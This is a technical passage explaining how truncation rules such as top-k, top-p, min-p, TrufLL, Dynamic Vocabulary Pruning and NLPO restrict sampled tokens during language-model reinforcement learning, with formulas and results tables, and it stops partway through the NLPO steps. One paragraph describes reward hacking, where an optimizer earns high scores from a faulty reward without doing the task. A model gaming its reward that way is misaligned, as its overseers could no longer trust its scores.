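# Restricting the sampled vocabulary during language-model reinforcement learning

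## How language-model reinforcement learning samples tokens, and what truncation changes

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself has written. The model answers a batch of prompts, a reward function scores each answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. Engineers use the method to fit models to human preferences, where the reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict what people like, and to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

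The model writes a rollout one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. By default, any token in the vocabulary may come next. Restricting the sampled vocabulary means forbidding most tokens at each position. An engineer may allow only the few most likely tokens, those that another model ranks highly, or those that a grammar permits. This takes only a few lines of code, but the consequences are harder to follow because the probabilities used to pick tokens also enter the formula for the update.

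### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) treats generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a task that an agent carries out step by step. The state $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far. An action is one token $y_t$ from the vocabulary $V$, and its only effect is to append that token to the state. The episode ends when the model emits its end-of-text marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward is usually a single number for the whole text, given only at the end.

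Language-model reinforcement learning involves many more possible actions than most reinforcement learning. In CartPole, a textbook exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the only two actions are pushing the cart left or right. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position, and T5, another early language model, chooses among 32,000. There are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of just twenty GPT-2 tokens. Many programmers ignore the individual steps and treat the entire response as one action with one reward, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the bandit view. The token-level view, which treats each token as an action, is more useful for a restricted vocabulary because the restriction applies anew at each position.

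At each position the network outputs one real number per token, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u/T)}$$

This distribution is the policy. A temperature $T$ below one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above one spreads it more evenly. Every token with a finite logit has a nonzero probability, so an unrestricted model can in principle produce any token at any position.

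Entropy, $H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum, when all four tokens are equally likely, is 1.39. Engineers watch entropy closely during training. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) describes how the model stops exploring and its accuracy levels off when entropy collapses, and how the responses degrade when entropy explodes.

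### From a reward to an update

The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. One cannot differentiate through the reward itself, which is merely a score on finished text. But $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and this identity turns the gradient of the expectation into another expectation, one that samples can estimate:

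$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected; in the simplest case it is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the batch. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average, because the probabilities sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(v)] = \nabla \sum_v \pi(v) = 0$. This cancellation requires that the tokens come from the same $\pi$ whose logarithm appears in the formula. Truncated sampling violates that condition, which biases the update.

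If each position had its own logits, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a sampled token $a$ would change them by $\eta A (e_a - \pi)$, where $e_a$ is one for token $a$ and zero for the rest. If the four-token model draws its second token and the advantage $A$ is 1, that token's logit rises by $0.70\eta$, and the other three fall by $0.50\eta$, $0.15\eta$ and $0.05\eta$. The update therefore changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, including any that the model had no chance of drawing.

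Rollouts are expensive, and engineers like to take more than one gradient step on each batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, however, the weights are no longer the ones that wrote the text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with an importance ratio, the sampled token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

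$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much based on one batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 doesn't improve the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.24.

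PPO also trains a value network, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from each unfinished text and so supplies the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

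If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives 0.75 for the correct responses and −0.25 for the others. These values are then divided by the standard deviation to get the advantages, though some implementers skip this step. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so training on a correct response raises the probability of its unhelpful tokens as well as its useful ones.

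An optimizer that chases a score will exploit the score's defects. Reward hacking is the name for gaining a high score from the reward function without doing what it was meant to measure. Ramamurthy and colleagues point out that where the reward is itself a neural network, nonsense that scores well is easy to find. The usual guard is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

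$$\hat R_t = R_t - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$$

Averaged over samples, the term in parentheses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Removing the penalty made high rewards easy to reach, but it also raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under an independent language model. The penalty has become less common, and according to Lambert, many who train models on checkable answers have switched it off entirely.

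These formulas assume a single policy, but large training systems have two. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts and a separate training framework such as Megatron-LM computes the gradients. The engine draws its tokens from a distribution called the sampler, $\mu$. The framework differentiates the log-probabilities of a model called the learner, whose distribution is $\pi$. Even with identical weights, $\mu$ and $\pi$ differ slightly because the two programs round numbers differently, and truncation adds a deliberate difference.

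### Top-k, top-p and min-p

The common truncation rules were invented for generating text with finished models, where no update follows. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, observed that sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable by itself, which together receive more probability than they deserve. The remedy is to cut the tail off. A rule selects a kept set $S$ from the current probabilities, a token mask sets every other token to zero, and division by the kept mass $\pi(S)$ makes the remainder sum to one:

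$$\mu(v) = \begin{cases} \pi(v)/\pi(S) & \text{if } v \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes truncation rules that differ only in how they choose $S$, the set of tokens to keep. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.

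With top-p at 0.9, the first two of the same four tokens are not enough, because their probabilities sum to 0.80. Adding the third brings the total to 0.95, so top-p keeps three tokens and excludes the fourth. Dividing by the kept mass of 0.95 gives probabilities of 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 and 0. The sampler's entropy is 0.99 nats, compared with 1.14 for the learner.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Kept mass | Sampler's probabilities |
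|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.00 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.150, 0.050 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.625, 0.375, 0, 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.526, 0.316, 0.158, 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.150, 0.050 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.526, 0.316, 0.158, 0 |

A fixed $k$ suits some positions and not others. After "she opened the", hundreds of nouns are reasonable, and a small $k$ excludes most of them. Halfway through a familiar name, only one token is right, and a large $k$ keeps dozens of wrong ones, whose probabilities then rise in the rescaling. Holtzman and colleagues criticized top-k for this and proposed top-p, which keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked. In their measurements, the set of kept tokens, called the nucleus, usually contained between one and a thousand tokens. Top-p also never discards more than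 $1-p$ of the probability, whereas top-k can discard a large share wherever the distribution is flat. This second difference matters little for generating a story but has some importance in training.

Temperature affects how many tokens truncation keeps, because sampling programs commonly apply temperature first. At $T = 0.5$ the four probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and top-p at 0.9 keeps two tokens. At $T = 2$ they become 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12, and the same rule keeps all four. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p for high temperatures. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows, the model gives the next word "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. At $T = 3$ that falls to 34.4 per cent. Top-p raises it only to 38.2 per cent because it keeps so many poor candidates, while min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight"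 and raises "light" to 80.9 per cent. They recommend a min-p fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. At temperatures up to 0.5 they found no difference between min-p and top-p beyond the margin of error, so the choice matters most at temperatures well above that.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) offers a conditional reason, beyond better-looking text, to think that truncation removes wrong tokens. If the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than $\delta$, then a cut at any probability of $1 - e^{-\delta}$ or higher removes every token that could not truly occur. Such a cut may also remove tokens that are rare but correct, which does little harm in story writing but may do much more in training.

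### Other things that go by the name of truncation

Papers on this subject use the same word for two unrelated practices. Truncated importance sampling concerns the small numerical disagreement between the inference engine and the training framework. The engineer multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's and caps that ratio at a constant $C$, so that no single token can dominate the update:

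$$\tilde\rho_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)},\ C\right)$$

Open Instruct, a public training framework, sets $C = 2$. The cap limits the weight of tokens the engine has already drawn. It does not affect which tokens the engine may draw, so a system can use it with a full or restricted vocabulary.

A truncated response is one that reached the length limit before the model had finished. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a model with two billion parameters, about 30 per cent of responses hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. Some engineers count such a response as a failure and train on it with zero reward. Others leave it out of the loss, which they call masking. This can be confused with token masking, which removes candidates from the vocabulary before the model draws a token.

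### Why restrict rollouts at all

A language model explores by sampling tokens, so forbidding some of them during training needs a justification. The oldest one is the size of the vocabulary. Ramamurthy and colleagues hypothesized that the enormous number of possible actions is a core cause of instability in reinforcement learning on language models. To reduce that number, they designed NLPO, a variant of PPO that takes its token mask from an older copy of the policy.

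Another argument for truncation is that the low-probability tail is unreliable. When Wang and colleagues sampled from their model with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95, the kept tokens held an average of 0.99 of the probability mass. At that rate, an unrestricted response of a thousand tokens would contain about ten from outside the kept set, and each would become part of the context for everything after it. The result can be nonsense, and a faulty reward function may score the nonsense highly, which would train the model to write more of it.

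Finally, some outputs are useless unless they are well formed. For example, a program that reads JSON, a common text format for structured data, cannot read an object with a missing bracket. A grammar can rule out tokens that would cause such an error before the model writes them.

Training runs often use truncation without anyone having chosen it. Wang and colleagues surveyed training software and published recipes, and found that truncation came from the default settings of frameworks and from generation settings that came with the original model. The framework ROLL, for instance, defaults to a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50.

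Truncation also has two drawbacks. The first is reduced exploration. A token outside the kept set never appears at that position in any rollout, so if it would have started a better answer, the learner never receives a reward for that answer. The second is bias in the update. Importance ratios assume that the sampler gives some probability to every token to which the learner gives any, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Two softmax distributions with finite logits always satisfy this assumption, but a token mask violates it, which creates a support mismatch. In the four-token example, the learner still gives the last token a probability of 0.05, but the sampler never draws it.

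## Choosing which tokens the policy may sample

The rules of a strategy game determine which moves are legal, and a grammar determines which tokens can come next in program code. Ordinary prose has no fixed rules for which words can come next, so an engineer who wants to restrict the vocabulary must use a language model to choose which tokens to keep. That model can be a separate one with frozen weights, an older copy of the policy, or the policy being trained. The choice affects how well the mask suits the task, how much compute it takes, and whether the model still needs the mask after training.

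### Masks from the rules of a game

Researchers who trained agents to play computer games met the problem first. Dota 2, a team strategy game, has 1,837,080 possible actions, and many are illegal at any given moment, such as buying an item without enough gold. Programmers replaced the logits of illegal actions with a large negative number before the softmax, usually without explaining why the update should still be correct. Huang and Ontañón (2020) explained why in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

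In the paper's example, a policy has four actions whose logits are all 1, so each action has probability 0.25. The agent samples the first action and earns a reward of 1, which gives a gradient of (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) with respect to the logits. If the third action is illegal, overwriting its logit with −10⁸ changes the probabilities to (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33) and the gradient to (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update doesn't change the illegal action's logit.

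This is a valid policy gradient because the masked distribution is a differentiable function of the weights, as the policy gradient theorem requires. A mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The result is the gradient of the masked policy's expected reward. A learner that computes its log-probabilities over the kept set in this way is a renormalized learner, and its probabilities match the ones that produced the sample. This proof doesn't cover how the policy behaves once the mask is removed.

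Naive masking, as Huang and Ontañón call it, is a shortcut that applies the mask only during sampling and computes the gradient from the ordinary softmax. In the four-action example, every action earns the same reward, so a correct update should average to zero. Over the three legal draws, the masked gradient averages to zero, but the unmasked gradient averages to (0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083). The unmasked update lowers the illegal action's logit and raises the others, although no reward distinguishes them. This matters because a neural network uses the same weights in every state, and an action that is illegal in one state may be the best move in another.

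Huang and Ontañón tested the alternatives in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game, where a PPO agent learned to harvest resources. Larger maps have more illegal actions. The chance that a random choice picks a unit the agent can command falls from 12.5 per cent on a 4×4 map to about 0.35 per cent on a 24×24 map. The table gives averages over four runs. "Training needed" is the share of training steps before the agent's recent average return exceeded 40.

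| Treatment of illegal actions | Return, 4×4 | Return, 24×24 | Training needed, 4×4 | Training needed, 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask in sampling and gradient | 40.0 | 40.0 | 9% | 18% |
| Mask in sampling only | 59.6 | 38.5 | 12% | 49% |
| Penalty of 0.01 per illegal action | 40.0 | 0.5 | 14% | never |

Naive masking worked, and it scored best on the smallest map because the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But it was slow on the large map, and the KL divergence between successive policies was far higher than with any other method, which Huang and Ontañón expect to cause problems on harder tasks. This evidence is modest because it comes from one simple game and four runs. The same kind of error also occurs in language-model training. Among 55 training setups with a disclosed sampler, Wang and colleagues found seven that left a mismatch between sampler and learner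 uncorrected.

The penalty in the last row is an alternative to a mask. The agent may try any action but loses reward for illegal ones. On maps of 10×10 and above, no penalty that Huang and Ontañón tried brought the average return above 1, because the agent rarely found a legal action that earned reward. When they removed the mask from agents that had trained with it, the return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the largest.

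Researchers also applied masks to text adventure games, where the actions are written commands. For the game Zork, *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) used the game's error messages to train a second network to predict which of more than a thousand commands to eliminate. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) instead trained a language model on records of human play to propose a short list of commands, from which a reinforcement-learning agent chose.

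### A frozen language model as the mask: TrufLL

Both of those methods select among whole commands. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe et al., 2021) introduced TrufLL, which restricts the choice of each word in a sentence. The goal was to train a language model from random weights using only reinforcement learning. A random policy gives every word about the same probability, so its rollouts are incoherent and almost never earn a reward. A frozen language model can supply the grammar that the policy lacks.

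The task was visual question generation. The policy receives an image and an answer, such as a photograph of a cat and the word "black", and must write a question that has this answer. A separate question-answering model then receives the image and the question, and the reward depends on whether its answer matches. Martin and colleagues used two datasets. CLEVR contains computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and has a vocabulary of 86 words. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. VQAv2 contains photographs and has a vocabulary of 14,810 words. Its reward is $e^{-r/2}$ if the right answer ranks $r$th among the answering model's ten best guesses, and 0 otherwise. The policy was a single-layer recurrent network with 64 or 256 units, which is tiny by present standards.

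At each position, the frozen model assigns a probability $f(w)$ to every word, given the question so far. A truncation function turns these probabilities into a kept set, and the policy samples the next word from its own distribution restricted to that set. The gradient uses the same restricted distribution, as in Huang and Ontañón's correct version. Because the frozen model never receives the image, it can exclude "run" where a noun is required, but it cannot exclude "car" when the picture has no car. The policy has to learn from the reward to avoid such words.

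Martin and colleagues compared four truncation functions. Top-k and top-p work as usual, but on $f$ instead of the policy's own probabilities. The probability threshold keeps every word with $f(w) > \alpha$. Sample(k) draws $k$ words from $f$ with replacement and keeps the words drawn.

Unlike the other three functions, Sample(k) keeps a random set of words. A word enters the set with probability $1-(1-f(w))^k$. With $k = 20$, a word has a 64 per cent chance of inclusion if the frozen model gives it 5 per cent probability, and a 2 per cent chance if the model gives it 0.1 per cent. Sample(k) therefore occasionally includes unlikely words that the other three functions always exclude in the same context.

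Martin and colleagues also compared two kinds of frozen model. The task-specific model was trained on the dataset's own questions, and the generic model was not. For CLEVR, the generic model was a small network trained on two related collections of text. For VQAv2, it was GPT-2 with a hundred sample questions in its prompt. The results with the generic model matter more, because the goal was to avoid needing a labeled dataset. The score in the table is the share of generated questions for which the answering model ranked the intended answer first. The TrufLL rows use the probability threshold.

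| Training method | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| PPO from scratch | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PPO from scratch, KL penalty toward the task-specific model | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| PPO from scratch, KL penalty toward the generic model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| TrufLL, task-specific model | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| TrufLL, generic model | 0.48 | 0.34 |

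On VQAv2, PPO from scratch produced a policy that wrote "Amazing" repeatedly. The most informative comparison is with the two KL-penalty rows, which use the same frozen models as TrufLL but only penalize the policy for departing from them. With GPT-2, the VQAv2 score was 0.01 with the penalty and 0.34 with TrufLL's mask. A penalty still leaves all 14,810 words available at every position, and a random policy rarely gets through a whole question without picking a wrong word.

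Questions could score well without resembling human ones. On VQAv2, CIDEr, which measures overlap with the reference questions, was 0.04 for TrufLL with GPT-2 and 0.98 for a model trained with supervision and then PPO. For the black cat, that model wrote "What color is the cat?", while TrufLL with GPT-2 wrote "What color can these cats look like in real life?" It also wrote "What was that?" for two unrelated photographs, whose answers were "horse" and "helmet".

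Automatic measures of overlap can underrate a valid but unusual question, so human judgments are a useful check. *Learning Natural Language Generation with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the work, reports a study in which 53 participants compared pairs of questions for VQAv2 images. Participants preferred the supervised model to TrufLL with GPT-2 on language quality by 53 to 47 per cent (28 votes to 25), and on fit to the image and answer by 77 to 23. They preferred TrufLL with GPT-2 on originality, meaning distance from the reference question, by 70 to 30. TrufLL with the task-specific mask did worse on language quality than the GPT-2 version, losing to the supervised model by 66 to 34. Martin and colleagues describe the GPT-2 version as an excellent trade-off between language quality, diversity and fit to the image, but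 the votes support the claims about language quality and diversity better than the claim about fit.

A model can be original in this sense and still repeat itself. Martin and colleagues generated ten questions for the same CLEVR image and answer and measured how much they overlapped, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.95 for TrufLL and 0.44 for the supervised model. It was still between 0.87 and 0.89 when a wider mask allowed the twenty most likely words at each position. On VQAv2, the overlap was 0.83 for TrufLL with GPT-2 and 0.80 for the supervised model, so Martin and colleagues attribute the repetition on CLEVR to its small vocabulary and artificial language.

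Martin and colleagues also applied TrufLL to a policy that had already had supervised training, which is closer to present-day training, where the starting model is already fluent. From the same starting point, TrufLL scored 0.61 on CLEVR, compared with 0.44 for plain PPO, but only 0.33 on VQAv2, compared with 0.41. They suggest that, with a large vocabulary, the language a policy learns from supervised data differs greatly from the language it learns under TrufLL. If so, a mask from another model may exclude words that the policy already uses well.

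### Training a policy to do without its mask

A policy trained with TrufLL needs the frozen model at every word, even after training, because the reward only ever shaped the masked policy. Martin and colleagues tried to remove this dependence. They still drew words from the masked distribution $\mu$, but they corrected the update with an importance ratio so that it would apply to the unrestricted policy $\pi$. Since $\mu_{\text{old}}(w) = \pi_{\text{old}}(w)/\pi_{\text{old}}(S)$ for every kept word, the ratio is

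$$\bar\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(w)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w)} \cdot \pi_{\text{old}}(S)$$

This is PPO's usual ratio multiplied by the kept mass. After training, Martin and colleagues removed the mask and measured both the score and the kept mass, the probability that the free policy gave to words the mask would have allowed. With the task-specific model on CLEVR, the score was 0.50, not far below the 0.56 achieved with the mask, and the kept mass was 0.96, so the policy had largely learned to stay within the mask. On VQAv2, the score was 0.07 and the kept mass was 0.08, so the policy gave 92 per cent of its probability to words that the frozen model would have excluded. A KL penalty toward the frozen model raised the kept mass to 0.71, but the score reached only 0.12.

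The low starting ratio is a likely cause. At the start of training, the policy spreads its probability almost evenly over 14,810 words. The main VQAv2 runs with the task-specific model used a threshold of $\alpha = 0.005$, which can never keep more than 200 words, so the kept mass begins at 1.4 per cent or less. The ratio therefore starts near 0.01, where ordinary PPO starts at 1. A better-than-expected question then has about a seventieth of its normal weight in the loss, alongside an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. A worse-than-expected question has no effect through the PPO term, because clipping removes the gradient for a negative advantage once the ratio is well below 1. On CLEVR the mask kept about 4 of 86 words, so the kept mass started at around 5 per cent and had much less far to rise.

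### The policy's own probabilities

A frozen model also never learns the task. If the reward favors a word to which the frozen model assigns a low probability, the policy cannot use that word, however long training lasts. NLPO addresses this by computing the mask from a copy of the policy that is refreshed at intervals. One can also compute the mask from the current policy, as top-k, top-p and min-p normally do. This requires no second model, and the mask changes as the policy learns, but a token that drops below the threshold cannot regain its place by being sampled and rewarded.

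The usual reason for cutting the tail is that improbable tokens make bad text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, give a numerical reason instead. Li and colleagues model the rounding differences between the inference engine and the training framework as noise. Each of the engine's logits equals the framework's logit plus an error $\varepsilon_k$ no larger than $\varepsilon_{\max}$. For small errors, the log-probability of token $a$, which has probability $p_a$, changes by

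$$(1-p_a)\,\varepsilon_a - \sum_{k \neq a} p_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

The probabilities in the sum add up to $1-p_a$, so neither part can exceed $\varepsilon_{\max}(1-p_a)$ in size. The mismatch $\Delta_a$ between the two log-probabilities therefore satisfies

$$|\Delta_a| \le 2\,\varepsilon_{\max}(1-p_a)$$

If the errors are at most 0.01, the log-probability of a token with probability 0.99 can shift by at most 0.0002. For a very rare token the limit is almost 0.02, a hundred times as much.

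The errors on rare tokens also tend to have the same sign. The engine samples from its own noisy probabilities, so a rare token is more likely to appear when noise has raised its probability. The engine therefore typically assigns the rare tokens it samples a higher probability than the framework does. These errors add up over a response instead of canceling. An average excess of 0.001 in log-probability per token over a thousand tokens makes the whole response 2.7 times as probable under the engine as under the framework.

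This analysis explains why confident predictions are safe, but it gives little guidance on where to set the cutoff. At a probability of 0.1, the bound is 90 per cent of its maximum, so a one-in-ten token is almost as exposed to mismatch as a one-in-a-million token, and masking every such token would severely impair the model. Li and colleagues describe "unbounded divergence" in the tail, but under their own noise model the mismatch never exceeds $2\varepsilon_{\max}$ per token. The case for removing only the extreme tail has to rest on their experiments.

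Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning (DVP) uses min-p with a very low threshold:

$$S = \{\, v : \pi(v) \ge \rho \cdot \max_u \pi(u) \,\}, \qquad \rho = e^{-13} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

The rule keeps every token whose logit is within 13 of the highest. The threshold is more than twenty thousand times lower than the lowest that Nguyen and colleagues recommend for ordinary text generation. The engine and the framework each apply the rule to their own logits and renormalize, and an importance ratio corrects for the remaining difference between the two masked distributions. The two sets of kept tokens can differ near the threshold. If the engine draws a token that the framework's mask excludes, the ratio is zero and the response contributes nothing to the update.

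Huang and Ontañón's proof assumed a mask that depends only on the state, but this mask also depends on the weights. Li and colleagues treat the kept set as a constant when they compute the gradient. This is exact for almost all values of the weights, because a small enough change in the weights leaves the kept set unchanged. The gradient omits the jump that occurs when a token crosses the threshold. With $\rho = e^{-13}$, such a token has a probability of at most about two in a million, so each jump is tiny.

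Pruning also changes the objective, since the optimizer now maximizes the reward of the masked policy. Li and colleagues bound the difference. At each position, the total variation distance between the masked and the unrestricted distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens) equals the excluded mass. These distances add up over a response of $T$ tokens, so

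$$|J_S(\theta) - J(\theta)| \le R_{\max} \cdot T \cdot (1 - Z_{\min})$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest kept mass at any position. The bound is only useful when the excluded mass is minute. Take a maximum reward of 1 and a response of 16,384 tokens, the limit in Li and colleagues' experiments. An excluded mass of $10^{-6}$ gives a bound of 0.016. An excluded mass of $10^{-4}$ gives 1.6, which is more than the reward can possibly change. Li and colleagues state that the kept mass is effectively 1 in nearly all contexts, but the bound depends on the worst context. For the everyday top-k and top-p settings that left Wang and colleagues with an average kept mass of 0.99, it guarantees nothing.

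The experiments used RLOO to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. RLOO is related to GRPO and sets the baseline for each response to the average reward of the other responses in its group. With no correction for the mismatch, the KL divergence between engine and framework rose rapidly and training collapsed. Truncated importance sampling left a persistent mismatch and gave disappointing scores. With DVP, the divergence stayed stable. Combining DVP with masked importance sampling, which discards samples whose ratios are too extreme, gave the best result on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its score was 26.55 per cent above the peak of the uncorrected run.

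That figure includes the effect of masked importance sampling and is measured against a run that collapsed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. The evidence comes from one model and one benchmark. Li and colleagues describe $e^{-13}$ as the best balance between bias and stability, but report scores only for that threshold. The stable divergence is the stronger finding because it appeared with DVP alone.

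### Choosing a rule and a threshold

Rules that give similar results at one position can give very different results at the next. The table shows the results of applying five rules to two invented distributions. In the peaked distribution, one token has probability 0.97, twenty have 0.001 each, and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01. In the flat one, a hundred tokens have 0.0099 each, and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01.

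| Rule | Peaked: tokens kept | Peaked: kept mass | Flat: tokens kept | Flat: kept mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 0.98 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 96 | 0.95 |
| Probability threshold, α = 0.05 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 1 | 0.97 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Min-p, fraction e⁻¹³ | 21 | 0.99 | 50,100 | 1.00 |

Top-k discards nine tenths of the probability in the flat case, which seriously distorts the policy gradient. A fixed probability threshold can leave no tokens, so it needs a fallback or a low setting. One setting Martin and colleagues tried, $\alpha = 1/|V|$, avoids the problem except when every word is exactly equally likely. Top-p limits the loss to 5 per cent everywhere, but in the peaked case it leaves only one token, so the policy explores nothing at that position. DVP's threshold falls with the top probability, so it removes the tail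 only where the model is confident.

Measured comparisons of these rules during training are scarce. The fullest one comes from Martin and colleagues, who tried several settings on CLEVR. These are their results with the generic frozen model:

| Truncation function | Average words kept | Score | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Probability threshold, α = 0.05 | 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
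| Probability threshold, α = 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Sample(k), k = 20 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Martin and colleagues conclude that rules with a varying set size produce better language than top-k, with a similar task score. The table doesn't quite establish this, because those rules also kept far fewer words than top-k did. Nobody ran top-k with $k = 4$, which would have been the fair comparison. Raising the probability threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 more than doubled CIDEr but also shrank the set from 3.3 words to 2.1, so a smaller set may account for much of the advantage.

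How tight the mask should be depends on what the policy can already do. TrufLL's policy began with no language ability, and restricting it to a few words made learning possible. A fluent model rarely needs such a tight mask, which can remove tokens it needs. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes "reasoning sparks", improbable tokens that open up useful lines of reasoning and that ordinary training tends to eliminate. Protecting them improved test accuracy by 2.66 percentage points over the baselines. These tokens are on average more probable than irrelevant ones in the same low range, which favors a low threshold, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold can fully separate them. If a fluent model has no particular fault to correct, an engineer can also leave the vocabulary unrestricted, as in the experiments in *Stale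 but Stable* (2026), which set top-p to 1 and turned top-k off.

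## NLPO step by step

Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO) is PPO with a token mask from a periodically refreshed copy of the policy. Ramamurthy and colleagues took masking from work on games by Zahavy, Huang and others, and the periodically refreshed copy from Q-learning, where an older copy of a network often computes the targets on which the network trains.

### One iteration of training

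NLPO uses four networks. The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates the text, the value network $V_\phi$ predicts the eventual reward, and the frozen starting model $\pi_0$ is the reference for the KL penalty. The masking policy $\pi_\psi$ determines which tokens the policy can sample. All four start from the same weights, except for the value network's final layer, which is initialized randomly and outputs a single number. PPO has no masking policy, so NLPO keeps one more model in memory and runs one more forward pass per token.

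There are two new settings, the top-p threshold $p$ and the number of iterations between refreshes of the copy. Ramamurthy and colleagues write this number as μ, which has nothing to do with the sampler μ. Let $N$ stand for it instead. One iteration then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Write the rollouts. At each position, run the masking policy on the text so far and find its top-p set. Run the current policy on the same text, set its probability for every token outside that set to zero, rescale, and draw the next token.
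3. Score the finished texts, and subtract the KL penalty at each token to get $\hat R_t$.
4. Compute the advantages from the penalized rewards and the value network's predictions:
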